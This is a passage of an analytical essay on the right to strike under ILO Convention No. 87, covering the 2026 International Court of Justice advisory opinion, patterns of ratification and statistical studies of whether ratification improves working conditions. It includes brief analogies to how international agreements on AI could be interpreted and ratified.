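His main remedy was to tie the principles firmly to the treaties. That would work only if people agreed on what the treaties meant, and they disagreed about those on freedom of association.

### A right the treaty does not name

The Conference adopted Convention No. 87 on 9 July 1948. Article 2 gives workers and employers the right to form and join organisations of their own choosing. Under Article 3, those organisations may write their own rules, elect their representatives, organise their activities and formulate their programmes. Article 10 defines an organisation as one whose purpose is to further and defend the interests of workers or of employers, and the word "strike" does not appear anywhere in the Convention.

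The right to strike did come up before the treaty was adopted. According to the International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the American Federation of Labor proposed in 1947 that the ILO examine how far countries protected that right. The UN's Economic and Social Council, which passed the subject of trade-union rights to the ILO, left that question out of its resolution. The ILO's secretariat then asked governments the narrower question of whether the treaty should specify that letting public officials form unions did not prejudge whether they could strike.

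Most governments that replied said yes. A few, including the Netherlands and Norway, wanted to keep strikes out of the proposed Convention. The secretariat observed that several governments had stressed, "justifiably it would appear", that the Convention was about freedom of association and not the right to strike. The Conference would consider strikes under a separate agenda item on conciliation and arbitration. The secretariat therefore left out even the clause on public officials.

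ILO supervisory bodies read the right to strike into Convention No. 87 over about forty years. The Committee on Freedom of Association took the first step in 1952, in a case about Jamaica, then a British colony. It called the right to strike an essential part of trade-union rights but did not connect it with the Convention.

| Year | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Committee on Freedom of Association | Striking is an essential part of trade-union rights |
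| 1959 | Committee of Experts | A ban on strikes may possibly conflict with Convention No. 87 |
| 1971 | Commission of Inquiry on Greece | Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike |
| 1973 | Committee of Experts | A general ban considerably restricts unions' right to organise their activities |
| 1977 | Committee on Freedom of Association | The right to strike is linked to Article 3 |
| 1992 | Committee of Experts | Article 3 includes recourse to strikes |

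Supporters of this reading sometimes make it look older than it is. The Committee of Experts turned to Article 3 in 1973, but OnLabor's *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* dates the Committee's reliance on that article to 1959. That year the experts wrote only of a "possibility" and based it on Article 8, which bars national law from impairing the Convention's guarantees.

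After the experts found a right to strike, they had to decide what followed from it. In a survey that the ILO (2023) included in its dossier for the Court, they treated keeping one's job during a strike as a normal legal consequence of the right. A government that ratified the Convention in the 1950s would have found nothing in the text about strikers' jobs, but by the 1990s the experts could criticise it for letting employers dismiss strikers.

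### Why employers blocked the Conference Committee

Employers on the Conference Committee, the three-party body that discusses cases of non-compliance in public, began to challenge the reading in 1989. They disputed both its content and the authority of the Committee of Experts to adopt it. The experts are independent jurists with a mandate to examine whether states apply the Conventions they have ratified. The employers argued that the experts had created an obligation the Conference had never voted on, and so had bypassed the process in which employers have a say. They pointed out that the ILO's Constitution gives the power to interpret Conventions to the International Court of Justice.

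The employers' complaint about authority has some force. It is hard to supervise a treaty without interpreting it, but the experts' reading had become much more detailed than the text. The employers' account was incomplete, however, because the Committee on Freedom of Association had reached the same conclusion about strikes, and a third of its members come from the employers' group, although they serve as individuals.

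It took the employers 23 years to move from criticism to obstruction. OnLabor's *From the Shop Floor to World Court*, which is sympathetic to the unions, suggests they did so because an opinion from Geneva could now have consequences elsewhere. Human rights courts had started to rely on ILO standards, and negotiators were writing them into trade agreements and guidelines for multinational companies. The timing fits this explanation, since in 2008, for example, the European Court of Human Rights took Convention No. 87 into account in a judgment against Turkey.

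The confrontation came at the June 2012 Conference, just after the experts had published a survey of the fundamental Conventions with a section on strikes. The Conference Committee can discuss individual countries only after employers and workers have agreed on a list. The employers refused to discuss any case that involved the right to strike, the two groups could not agree, and the Committee examined no cases that year. The dispute was about one right under one treaty, but governments accused of violating other treaties also avoided examination.

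A year later the employers asked the experts to state in their reports that their views were neither authoritative nor binding. The Conference Committee went back to examining cases, but its conclusions have omitted the right to strike ever since. In practice this gave the employers much of what they wanted from the public side of supervision, though the experts continued in their written reports to criticise restrictions on strikes.

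Talks in February 2015 eased the tension. The government members of the Governing Body declared that workers could not fully enjoy freedom of association without a right to strike. Employers and workers jointly recognised a right to take industrial action but did not agree on whether Convention No. 87 protects it. The employers objected to an international right to strike whose limits the experts would set, though they had never denied that many national laws include such a right.

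### The question the ILO asked, and the one it dropped

In July 2023 the leader of the workers' group asked for a referral to the Court. As the ILO's *Introductory Note* (2023) explains, the request relied on Article 37 of the Constitution, under which the Court decides disputes about the interpretation of a Convention. Thirty-six governments backed the request. The ILO had hardly ever used this procedure to have a Convention interpreted. The Court's predecessor had interpreted one on night work by women in 1932, but the present Court had never interpreted any.

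The Governing Body approved the referral on 10 November 2023, by 33 votes to 21 with two abstentions, according to the ILO's *Request for Advisory Opinion*. If the 14 worker members all voted yes and the 14 employer members all voted no, the governments split 19 to 7. China and Russia were among the governments opposed, according to The Geneva Observer's *Seized by the ILO, the International Court of Justice Will Rule*. China had removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982.

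Employers had argued in 2013 that only the Court could interpret a Convention, but in 2023 they opposed asking it to. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE), which speaks for employers at the ILO, wanted the three groups to settle the scope and limits of the right to strike through negotiation. IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue* describes the vote as a request to decide whether the experts' guidance was the only legitimate ILO guidance on strikes, which was not the question the ILO sent.

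The workers' original letter had contained a second question, closer to the one the IOE described, about whether the Committee of Experts was competent to derive a right to strike from the Convention and, if so, to specify its scope, limits and conditions of use. The draft resolution before the Governing Body still included this question, but the members removed it before voting and asked the Court only whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike of workers and their organisations. Some participants asked the judges to widen the question, but the judges declined because they did not want to reinstate something the Governing Body had deliberately removed.

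### How the Court reached its answer

On 21 May 2026 the Court answered yes, by ten votes to four. The judges applied the rules for interpreting treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires a court to begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The court must also consider any later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning, and other relevant rules of international law. Article 32 allows it to use other evidence, such as the drafting history, to confirm the result or resolve an ambiguity.

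The majority held that the Convention's text does not exclude strikes just because it does not mention them. Article 3 protects the "activities" of workers' organisations, and in ordinary usage an activity is any action taken in pursuit of an objective. Article 10 defines the objective as defending workers' interests. A strike is a stoppage or slowdown by workers to enforce or resist demands, so it can count as such an activity. The Convention lets states limit its guarantees for the army and the police and requires unions to respect the law of the land, but nothing in it rules out strikes.

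This step shows only that the words could cover strikes. "Activities" could cover almost anything a union does, from printing leaflets to blockading a port, and the Convention surely does not protect all of it. The majority therefore relied on the Convention's purpose, which it took to be freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions. Striking is one of the main ways workers pursue that aim, so the majority concluded that protecting freedom of association includes protecting strikes.

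The Court had more difficulty with the states' later practice. A significant majority of the states that have ratified the Convention accept that it protects strikes, but Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed that reading in the proceedings. The Court held that it could not find that the parties had agreed on the meaning because of this open disagreement. National laws and court decisions did not settle the matter either.

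The judges found firmer support in the two UN human rights Covenants of 1966. The Covenant on economic and social rights expressly protects the right to strike, subject to national law, and both Covenants refer to Convention No. 87. Nearly every state bound by the Convention has also joined at least one Covenant. The four exceptions are the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia, which the Court considered separately. The Comoros had told ILO supervisors that it recognised the right, and Kiribati had amended its strike law after they asked. The Court's only evidence for Saint Lucia was that it had not objected since 1980.

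The Covenants can also be used to argue that the disputed labour treaty does not include a right to strike. The economic and social Covenant lists that right separately from the right to form trade unions, which seems unnecessary if the right to form unions already includes it. The overlap in membership shows that most states accept a right to strike somewhere in international law, but it is weaker evidence that they accepted one when they ratified the labour treaty.

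The Court then found the drafting history inconclusive. Governments had mostly answered a question about public officials, and in the majority's view the drafters left the general question open. Some participants wanted the Court to give this history extra weight because employers and workers had helped to write the Convention. The judges refused and applied the same rules as for any other treaty, although the ILO has long given its unusual way of making treaties as its reason for refusing reservations.

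Finally, the majority reused some of the earlier evidence to confirm its reading under Article 32. The practice of most states could support the reading even though it did not prove that all states agreed. So could regional human rights treaties and the decisions of the courts that apply them. The Court also gave "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, but said it had no duty to follow them.

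### Where the judges disagreed

Judge Peter Tomka, one of the four dissenters, thought the majority had extended the treaty beyond what states had accepted. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that he read it as protecting the "formation, autonomy and internal administration" of workers' and employers' organisations. The majority has the better argument on this point, because Article 3 lists administration and activities separately, and a union can hardly defend its members' interests without dealing with the employer.

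Tomka's case is stronger on the drafting history. Julia Emtseva, a law professor at HEC Paris, summarises it in Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026). Tomka argued that the negotiators discussed the right to strike only briefly and treated it as a side issue, which "leaves little doubt" that they did not mean to include it. He accused the majority of "cherry-picking". The secretariat's remark that the Convention was not about the right to strike supports him. But the secretariat had written a year earlier that the question related directly to freedom of association, and moving a subject to another agenda item is not the same as rejecting it. Novitz and Hendy, who support the ruling, believe the debates of 1947 clearly show a concern to protect strikes, but the record is too thin to justify that much confidence on either side.

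In his dissent, Tomka also disputed the experts' authority, arguing that states had contested their reading too persistently for it to serve as authoritative guidance. He thought that by giving it "great weight", the Court had in effect answered the question the Governing Body had withdrawn. Judge Xue, another dissenter, described the opinion as an "exercise of human rights advocacy". Some judges in the majority also had doubts. Judge Bhandari preferred "due weight", because "great weight" came from an earlier case about a UN human rights committee, a different kind of body.

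Vice-President Sebutinde, by contrast, found the text so clear that she saw no need to consult the drafting history. Judge Cleveland wrote that workers "do not form organizations to play cards", meaning that without strikes they lack the leverage to bargain. This argument explains well why unions need the right to strike, but it does not show that the governments of 1948 agreed to protect it.

Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, welcomes the outcome but makes a similar criticism, agreeing that freedom of association would be illusory without strikes but wanting reasoning that respected state consent more closely. This objection is weaker for states that ratified later. Kiribati ratified in 2000, when the experts' reading had been public for years, and could have stayed out. A government that ratified soon after 1948 had no such warning, and the ILO's withdrawal rules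 made it hard to leave later.

### What remains undecided

The Court ended by stating that its conclusion did not decide the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike. Most disputes about strikes concern these matters. A government that requires three weeks' notice of a strike, bans nurses from striking or orders a cooling-off period can accept the opinion in full and still argue that its law complies.

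Alan Bogg, a labour lawyer at the University of Bristol who has represented a British union in court, thinks the opinion settles more than this. In *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice* (2026), he notes that the Court's definition of a strike covers slowdowns as well as full stoppages. He reads its emphasis on labour conditions as protecting some political strikes and some strikes in support of workers at other firms. This is a reasonable inference, but the Court only gave a definition and then declined to rule on the scope of the right to strike. Bogg himself doubts that the opinion will change European judgments that have upheld a British ban on secondary strikes and a German ban on strikes by civil servants. He thinks it mainly prevented a reversal, since a ruling the other way could have unsettled decades of case law.

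Emtseva concludes that the employers had always cared more about who defines the right than about whether it exists, and that the opinion leaves them free to continue that argument. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do, though this one should carry more authority than usual inside the ILO because the Constitution refers such disputes to the Court "for decision". But the Committee of Experts still cannot issue binding rulings on what the right includes, and the Conference Committee still needs employers and workers to agree before it can discuss a country.

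### Responses since May 2026

Unions treated the opinion as a victory. The Canadian Labour Congress' *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026), published the day after the opinion, cites it in a warning against weakening Canada's national labour code. *Right to strike upheld* (2026), from the regional trade union body ITUC-Asia Pacific, welcomes the legal clarity the opinion gives the ILO's supervisors.

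Lawyers for employers have emphasised that the Court did not address the scope of the right to strike. Littler's *International Court of Justice Recognizes Right to Strike*, from an American law firm that represents employers, quotes the limiting passage and restates the employers' long-held view that strikes belong under national law and practice. The firm still expects the opinion to have practical effects. Although nobody can enforce it directly, it could affect employers in the many countries where courts and legislators consult ILO Conventions.

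Governments had been cautious well before the ruling. The United Kingdom withdrew its written statement in October 2024, a few months after a change of government, and the United States withdrew its own in September 2025. Both asked the Court not to publish the statements, though the United Kingdom still took part in the hearings. In October 2026, Novitz and Hendy criticised both Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and Keir Starmer's Labour government for taking a different approach from the Court's to the link between strikes and freedom of association and to the weight of the ILO's supervisory decisions. The ILO's Governing Body was due to consider the opinion in November 2026.

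The opinion would have to change how many countries act before the right to strike is widely respected. Emtseva reports that 87% of countries violate it. About 84% of ILO members have ratified Convention No. 87, so many of the countries that violate the right must have accepted the treaty that protects it.

### Choosing an interpreter before the dispute

The delegates of 1948 could agree on the word "activities" partly because they did not have to decide whether it included strikes. Leaving that question open was not necessarily a mistake. A treaty that spelled out the right to strike might have won fewer votes and far fewer ratifications, and the Convention protected unions in many other ways in the meantime. But someone else then had to decide what the word meant, at a time when governments and employers had established positions to defend.

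The ILO's Constitution named the Court as the official interpreter, but 75 years passed before anyone asked it about this Convention. Unions had little reason to risk losing a reading that favoured them, and employers could gain more by contesting the experts' reading than by seeking a final ruling. Meanwhile, the experts interpreted the treaty because their work required it. They could respond to new cases quickly and in detail, but employers, one of the ILO's three groups, did not accept their authority. An interpretation negotiated among all three groups would have had more legitimacy, though any group content with the deadlock could prolong it.

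An international agreement on AI values would face the same choice. Suppose governments, companies and unions all endorse human oversight of automated dismissals, and an employer has one person approve two hundred dismissals an hour. A panel of experts might find that this is not oversight. The employer could reply that it had kept its promise to involve a person, and that nobody had given the panel power to add a time limit. Unless the parties had accepted an interpreter in advance, they could all keep claiming to honour the agreement while disagreeing about what it required.

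Naming a court in the agreement would help only if someone had a reason to use it and the losing side could not stop them. At the ILO, a simple majority of the Governing Body was enough to send the strike question to court over the employers' objections. Speed would matter more for AI than it did for strikes. The Governing Body asked for an urgent answer and waited two and a half years, long enough for a company to replace the software in dispute several times. If the agreement explicitly gave experts the power to decide first, they could do so much sooner, with a right of appeal to a court. The ILO's members could have asked whether their own experts had that power, but they removed that question from the request.

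## Ratification records: which states commit, and why

A ruling on what a Convention means matters most to the states that have ratified it. Nearly every country has now ratified the Conventions behind most of the core labour values. The table below covers the eight Conventions behind the four values of 1998. *Why do states commit to international labour standards?* (Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) provides the counts for the first seven, using the ILO's database.

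| Convention | Adopted | Subject | Ratifications before 1960 | Ratifications by November 2010 | Outside it in 2026, among the US, China and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 29 | 1930 | Forced labour | 67 | 174 | US |
| No. 87 | 1948 | Freedom of association | 56 | 150 | All three |
| No. 98 | 1949 | Collective bargaining | 70 | 160 | All three |
| No. 100 | 1951 | Equal pay for women and men | 39 | 168 | US |
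| No. 105 | 1957 | Abolition of forced labour | 43 | 169 | None |
| No. 111 | 1958 | Discrimination at work | 19 | 169 | US |
| No. 138 | 1973 | Minimum working age | – | 156 | US |
| No. 182 | 1999 | Worst forms of child labour | – | All 187 members by 2020 | None |

The minimum-age Convention gained ratifications fastest around the time of the Declaration. In *The Adoption of International Labor Standards Conventions*, Chau and Kanbur (2001) counted 59 ratifications in the Convention's first twenty years and 46 more between 1997 and 2001. Convention No. 87 had the most states left to ratify it after 2010, but its total has risen only from 150 to 158, the figure Associated Press (2026) reported in May.

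The two safety Conventions added to the list of fundamental Conventions in 2022 started with far fewer ratifications than the others, and governments are still ratifying them. Nine states registered 13 ratifications during the June 2026 Conference, according to eTrade for all (2026), and seven of those ratifications were of fundamental Conventions on forced labour or safety.

### Why every state accepted one treaty and 29 refuse another

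Tonga's ratification in August 2020 made No. 182 the first ILO Convention that every member had accepted. The treaty bans child slavery and trafficking, the use of children in armed conflict, prostitution and the drug trade, and work likely to harm children's health, safety or morals. No government defends these practices in public. States might have fought over what counts as harmful work, but the Convention lets each of them draw up its own list after consulting employers and workers. The minimum-age Convention is harder to accept because it also covers ordinary jobs that poor families may depend on.

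Convention No. 87 requires a government to tolerate organisations that it does not control and that may oppose it. China allows only one trade-union federation, under the leadership of the Communist Party. Some democracies have not ratified the Convention either, sometimes because of a single rule. Brazil's constitution permits only one union for each occupation in a given area, whereas the Convention lets workers form organisations of their own choosing. India has cited its limits on civil servants' union rights. Since the 1990s, governments have also known that ILO supervisors would expect them to protect strikes, so ratifying meant accepting more than the 1948 text.

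Nearly all states have ratified the treaties against forced labour, even though ending it can be very demanding. States are more likely to ratify a ban if no organised group will openly defend the conduct it covers. Among AI values, a ban on AI-generated images of child abuse therefore has an advantage over a right for workers to challenge an employer's software, which employers will oppose because it reduces their power.

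### The many treaties that few states join

The core Conventions have unusually many ratifications. The ILO had adopted 192 Conventions by May 2026, as the International Court of Justice noted in its opinion on strikes, and most of them deal with technical subjects such as particular industries, working hours or branches of social insurance. The 7,245 ratifications registered by the end of 2004 average about 39 per Convention, even with the core ones included. Some of the Conventions with few ratifications are old ones that newer treaties have replaced, while others would cost money to apply and the ILO has never promoted them as it has the core ones.

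Fear of competitors slowed ratification of the first Convention, which limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. The Conference adopted it in 1919, and India, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Romania and Bulgaria ratified it within three years, but progress then stalled. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi quote a House of Commons debate of April 1925 in which Thomas Shaw, a former Labour minister, said that Germany was about to ratify, that France would follow Germany, and that Belgium wanted an assurance that Britain, France and Germany would all ratify. The Conservative labour minister, Arthur Steel-Maitland, replied that counting other countries' ratifications without France and Germany was like staging *Hamlet* without the prince.

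Britain also had its own reasons for refusing, since employers and a powerful railway union opposed the Convention. Steel-Maitland may have found it convenient to blame foreigners, but the argument worked because it was plausible. The ILO existed to solve the problem he described, but a treaty that each state could join whenever it chose did not solve it.

### The largest states

The United States has ratified only two of the eight Conventions in the table, No. 105 in 1991 and No. 182 in 1999. China ratified both forced-labour treaties in 2022 but has not ratified either of the treaties on unions and bargaining, Nos. 87 and 98. India has not ratified those two either, according to a list from VVGNLI, the Indian government's labour institute. The list shows six fundamental Conventions that India has ratified, from forced labour in 1954 to the two on child labour in June 2017.

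China has about 770 million people in its labour force, India 600 million and the United States 170 million, out of about 3.7 billion worldwide. None of the three has ratified either of the two Conventions on unions, and their absence alone leaves out about two-fifths of the world's workers. A count of ratifications hides this, because Saint Lucia's counts as much as India's would.

These workers still have some protection, since American law covers many private-sector unions and the 1998 Declaration applies to all three countries. Missing ratifications would matter more for an AI treaty, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly American and Chinese. If the United States and China stayed out, a treaty with 158 parties could miss most of the developers it was meant to govern, although its members could still set conditions for selling AI systems in their markets.

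### How researchers study the decision to ratify

Researchers study how long each country took to ratify, because a simple comparison of members and non-members treats a country that ratified in 1950 the same as one that ratified in 1999. They count from when the ILO adopted the Convention, or from when the country became independent if that was later. For each year, they take the countries that have not yet ratified and compare those that ratify that year with those that do not.

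Suppose 50 countries have not ratified a Convention. For 25 of them, most of their trade rivals have ratified. Five of these 25 countries ratify this year, compared with two of the other 25. The chance of ratifying is therefore 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, or two and a half times as high when most rivals have ratified. Statisticians call this yearly chance the hazard rate. The usual method, a Cox model, makes such comparisons across all years and accounts for several characteristics at once. It also uses data from countries that never ratify, for every year they remain outside the Convention. The method cannot by itself show that the rivals' ratification caused a country to ratify.

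### Income, law and the cost of ratifying

Chau and Kanbur, economists at Cornell University, wanted to know whether ratification means anything. In their model, each country has a labour standard it would choose if the ILO did not exist. Ratifying brings a fixed benefit, such as technical help, but it also makes falling short of the ILO's standard more costly. In simplified notation, the net gain from ratifying is:

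*B* − *k* × (gap)²

Here *B* is the fixed benefit of ratifying, and the gap is the distance between the ILO's standard and the one the country would choose. The number *k* is larger when ratifying adds more to a country's loss from falling short. If *B* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.13, a country one unit below the ILO's standard gains 0.37 by ratifying, while a country three units below would lose 0.67 and stays out. If ratifying adds nothing to the loss from falling short, *k* is zero and the gap makes no difference.

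Chau and Kanbur tested whether ratification is an empty gesture. If it were, a country's circumstances should not predict when it ratifies. They followed 97 countries from 1950 to 1992 and examined four Conventions, on collective bargaining, forced labour, discrimination and the minimum age. Income per person, openness to trade, schooling, urbanisation and political freedom explained almost nothing about when countries ratified. Legal systems explained more, as countries with Scandinavian law tended to ratify sooner and those with socialist law later. Chau and Kanbur concluded that ratification imposes a burden and that states which ratify have higher standards than they would otherwise.

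The finding about legal systems is weaker than it sounds. Only four countries in the sample have Scandinavian law, and all four (Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden) also have strong unions and a long history of social democratic government. The socialist group oddly includes Morocco and Lesotho.

The conclusion about cost also depends on the assumption that the benefit of signing is unrelated to a country's circumstances. If some governments gain more prestige from a treaty than others, ratification would follow a pattern even if breaking the treaty cost nothing. Researchers also disagree about whether income matters. According to Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi, Boockmann and his co-authors found that richer countries, democracies and countries with left-wing parliamentary majorities were more likely to ratify.

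Chau and Kanbur found that a state was more likely to ratify the Conventions on collective bargaining and forced labour if more countries in its region, income group or export group had already done so. This effect appeared only among developing countries. When they grouped countries by respect for union rights in the 1990s, the effect for collective bargaining appeared only in the two groups with the worst records. Governments with bad records may have ratified because others were doing so, without meaning to change much. Another possible explanation is that they had the most to change, and so the most need to see their rivals ratify first.

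### Trade rivals or peers

Chau and Kanbur's groups mixed two kinds of influence, because a country's neighbours are often also its competitors. In *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi (2014) tried to separate them, using data on seven Conventions and 187 countries from 1948 to 2009. They measured rivalry between two countries by how similar their exports were, and peer ties by their shared membership of international organisations, where officials meet and can praise or embarrass one another. They found strong evidence that states follow both rivals and peers in ratifying.

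An earlier draft of *Why do states commit to international labor standards?*, which covered 1960 to 1999, reached a different result on trade competitors. It found that they mattered for only one of the seven Conventions, the 1957 Convention on forced labour, while peers mattered for five. The published article covered more years and measured export competition differently. Another measure, in its web appendices, supports the effect of competitors for every Convention except the one on minimum age. The published result on competitors therefore does not depend on a single measure, but the evidence that states imitate their peers has been more consistent.

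The draft also helps to explain how peers influence ratification. Sharing membership of organisations with countries that had ratified made a detectable difference, especially when those organisations had more developed structures, but sharing a language, religion or colonial past did not. This suggests that regular contact between officials matters more than a sense of kinship. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed what the officials said to one another.

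Peers probably have most influence when a government is undecided. The appendices test this with the equal-pay Convention, using the share of women in parliament as a rough measure of support at home. Among democracies, ratification by peers was clearly and positively associated with a government's own ratification only where women held between about 3% and 13% of seats. Where support was very weak, few people would have been there to use foreign examples, and where it was strong, the government might have ratified anyway. The result is suggestive at best, because it falls short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and the group with the most women in parliament contains only nine ratifications.

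Eight countries, beginning with the United Kingdom, Norway and Sweden, ratified Convention No. 87 in 1949 or 1950, when hardly any of their rivals or peers had done so. Seven of the eight were democracies with above-average incomes. An AI treaty would probably need similar countries to go first, and they would have to accept the competitive risk that British ministers refused to take in 1925.

### Explaining the rise around 1998

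The rise in ratifications began before the Declaration, which may have kept it going but cannot have started it. Chau and Kanbur date the rise to the second half of the 1990s and suggest that the ILO's campaign of May 1995 and trade ministers' endorsement of core standards in Singapore in 1996 may explain it. Botswana ratified all seven core Conventions of the time in 1997, a year before the Declaration.

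The campaign urged governments to ratify and offered them legal advice and technical help. The best sign that it worked is that ratifications surged for the core Conventions the ILO promoted, while most technical Conventions remained far behind.

Imitation can explain how the rise in ratifications spread, but not why it began when it did. Once a campaign has persuaded a few governments, their peers have a reason to follow, so the campaign and imitation explanations support each other. No study cited here separates the two effects for the years after 1998. Chau and Kanbur's data end in 1992, and Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi's study of a longer period does not isolate the campaign's effect.

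A more cynical explanation is that governments wanted a good reputation and expected ratification to require little of them. *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights* found that states which had ratified core Conventions tended to respect workers' rights less between 1981 and 2011. This fits the explanation, although it does not show what the governments intended. But if ratification required almost nothing, it is hard to see why 29 states would still refuse Convention No. 87. There is also little sign that governments were seeking material rewards. In research by Boockmann and his co-authors, foreign aid, International Monetary Fund loans and exports to rich democracies did not appear to affect ratification. The desire for a good reputation with little obligation better explains ratification by governments that already planned to ignore a treaty than the whole rise in ratifications.

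The Declaration also gave governments a reason to ratify that was unrelated to workers, because ratifying freed them from its annual reports. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi ended their first analysis at 1999 because the Declaration had changed what staying out involved. But governments that ratify must also report regularly, and the Committee of Experts examines those reports for breaches of the treaty, so ratifying would be a poor way to avoid scrutiny. The annual reports may have hastened ratification by governments that already meant to join, but in more than a quarter of a century they have not been enough to bring the United States, China or India into Convention No. 87.

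## Statistical studies: whether ratification changes working conditions

The United States, China and India have not ratified Convention No. 87, but this matters less if ratifying a Convention does little for workers. For more than thirty years, economists and political scientists have studied the effects of ratification, mostly by comparing countries that have ratified with countries that have not. Some studies found higher welfare spending or better laws after ratification, others found no effect, and two found that workers' rights got worse. The results differ partly because countries choose whether to ratify.

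### How a useless treaty can look effective

In a hypothetical group of ten countries, five score 80 out of 100 for working conditions and five score 40. The five with good conditions ratify a treaty because they already meet its terms, and no country's score changes. Because of this selection effect, a researcher who later compares the two groups finds that the countries that ratified score 40 points higher, although the treaty had no effect.

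Selection can also make an effective treaty look harmful. Suppose another treaty raises conditions by 10 points in every country that ratifies it, but only the five countries with poor conditions join, perhaps to repair their reputations. They rise from 40 to 50 while the others stay at 80. Ratifying countries still score 30 points lower than the rest, even though the treaty improved their conditions.

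Researchers can avoid both mistakes by comparing how much each group changed instead of where it ended up, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treaty. Suppose all ten countries start at 60, and an economic crisis is about to push five of them down to 45. Those five ratify, and with the treaty they fall only to 55. They still lose five points while the others lose none, so an effective treaty looks harmful again.

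| Invented case | Countries that ratify | Countries that stay out | True effect | Difference afterwards | Difference in changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with good conditions join a useless treaty | 80 → 80 | 40 → 40 | 0 | +40 | 0 |
| Countries with poor conditions join an effective treaty | 40 → 50 | 80 → 80 | +10 | −30 | +10 |
| Countries entering a crisis join an effective treaty | 60 → 55 | 60 → 60 | +10 | −5 | −5 |

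### Welfare spending and labour costs

Strang and Chang's *The International Labor Organization and the welfare state* studied social security spending between 1960 and 1980. Countries that had ratified more Conventions spent much more on welfare, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match). This could be entirely because generous welfare states ratify more Conventions, so Strang and Chang tested whether spending grew faster in countries that had recently ratified a Convention on welfare, after allowing for other national characteristics.

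Ratification was associated with higher welfare spending among 18 rich democracies, most clearly where spending had been low and workers had only a weak formal role in making policy. Strang and Chang suggest that the Conventions gave politicians a respectable model to cite when justifying a new programme. The result could have another cause, because a government that has decided to expand welfare may ratify a Convention as part of the same plan.

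Among 22 developing countries, ratification seemed to have no connection with social security spending. But such spending is a narrow measure of what the ILO does in poor countries, where the most important Conventions often protect workers' freedom. Strang and Chang mention that ILO Conventions, especially the one on forced labour, made labour law more humane in colonial Nigeria, a change that would not show up in welfare budgets.

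The evidence on labour costs conflicts. In *Reporting Compliance*, Ma (2024) cites Strang and Chang's study and a 1996 study by Dani Rodrik as evidence that higher wages and welfare provision often follow ratification. Robert Flanagan found no effect of ratification on labour costs, exports or foreign investment after controlling for other influences on them. According to Gardiner (2002), who described the study for Stanford's business school, American wages in Flanagan's data were 183 times Kenya's, although Kenya had ratified more labour standards. Output per worker differed by a similar factor. With differences this large, a small error in measuring productivity could hide a treaty's effect or make one appear where none exists, so labour costs are a poor measure of ratification's effects.

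### Working conditions and child labour

Flanagan also studied labour conditions directly, in about 100 countries between 1980 and 1999. To separate cause from effect, he tested whether ratifications and labour conditions each predicted the other five years later. Labour conditions predicted how many Conventions a country had ratified, but ratifications did not predict labour conditions. He concluded that ratification is purely symbolic and that countries ratify only the standards they already meet.

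The order of events is weaker evidence than Flanagan thought. Strang and Chang point out that governments sometimes pass new laws so that they can ratify a Convention. If a country improves its laws in 1975 in order to ratify in 1980, Flanagan's method treats an effect of the Convention as a cause of ratification. Flanagan's own examples also count against the claim that countries ratify only standards they already meet. Gardiner reports that Flanagan named Botswana, Senegal and the Central African Republic as countries with poor labour conditions, although they had ratified all the standards he examined.

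Child labour offers a more specific test, because the minimum-age Conventions have a clear purpose. In *The Effect of ILO Minimum Age Conventions on Child Labor*, Boockmann (2010) compared countries and found that by 1990 those that had ratified had no less child labour and no higher school attendance than those that had not. Boockmann also examined data on individual children from the 1990s. Children protected by the 1973 minimum-age Convention were hardly more likely to attend school than those without that protection.

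Selection could bias the comparison between countries in either direction. The data on individual children are harder to dismiss, although school attendance is an indirect measure of child labour, since many children both work and go to school. Weak enforcement is a likely reason for the result. Most countries now have minimum-age laws modelled on the ILO's, but *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* found little evidence that poor countries enforce them widely. Boockmann's data also predate most of the ratifications that followed the ILO's 1995 campaign, so they cannot show whether the campaign's technical help made a difference.

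### Could ratification make things worse?

In *The impact of ILO conventions on worker rights*, the political scientists Peksen and Blanton found that ratification was linked to less respect for workers' rights from 1981 to 2011. They covered seven core Conventions and modelled ratification and workers' rights together, because the same conditions may influence both.

Samwer, in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, reached a similar result for 132 countries over the same years. The outcome was a score from 0 to 2 for how far a country respects workers' rights. Samwer compared each country with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected every country in a given year. Each additional core Convention went with a score 0.026 lower before 1998 and 0.036 lower afterwards. At the later rate, a country that ratified all seven would score about a quarter of a point lower.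 (The paper gives −0.298 for the whole period, which is probably a misprint for about −0.03.)

The usual explanation is that some governments ratify to improve their reputation or trade prospects, with no plan to change anything. Other governments and campaigners see the ratification as progress and relax their pressure, so the government can mistreat workers with fewer consequences than before. Peksen and Blanton call this "radical decoupling".

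Some ratifications are certainly symbolic. Landlocked Luxembourg, for example, ratified several Conventions on work in the merchant marine in 1928. But a symbolic ratification would harm workers only if it also reduced the pressure on the government, and there is reason to doubt that it does. Ratifying an ILO Convention brings regular scrutiny from the Committee of Experts, so a government may well face more criticism than before. Samwer accepts that researchers still need to establish the mechanism.

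International pressure could also backfire by weakening domestic support for a ban on child labour. Doepke and Zilibotti (2009), in *Do International Labor Standards Contribute to the Persistence of the Child Labor Problem?*, modelled the politics of child labour in a poor country. Adult workers who compete with children for jobs have a reason to support a ban. If foreign boycotts and standards push children out of export factories and into family farms, those adults no longer face that competition and lose their reason to campaign. The argument is plausible, but it concerns outside pressure on particular industries and does not explain why ratifying a treaty on trade unions would harm workers.

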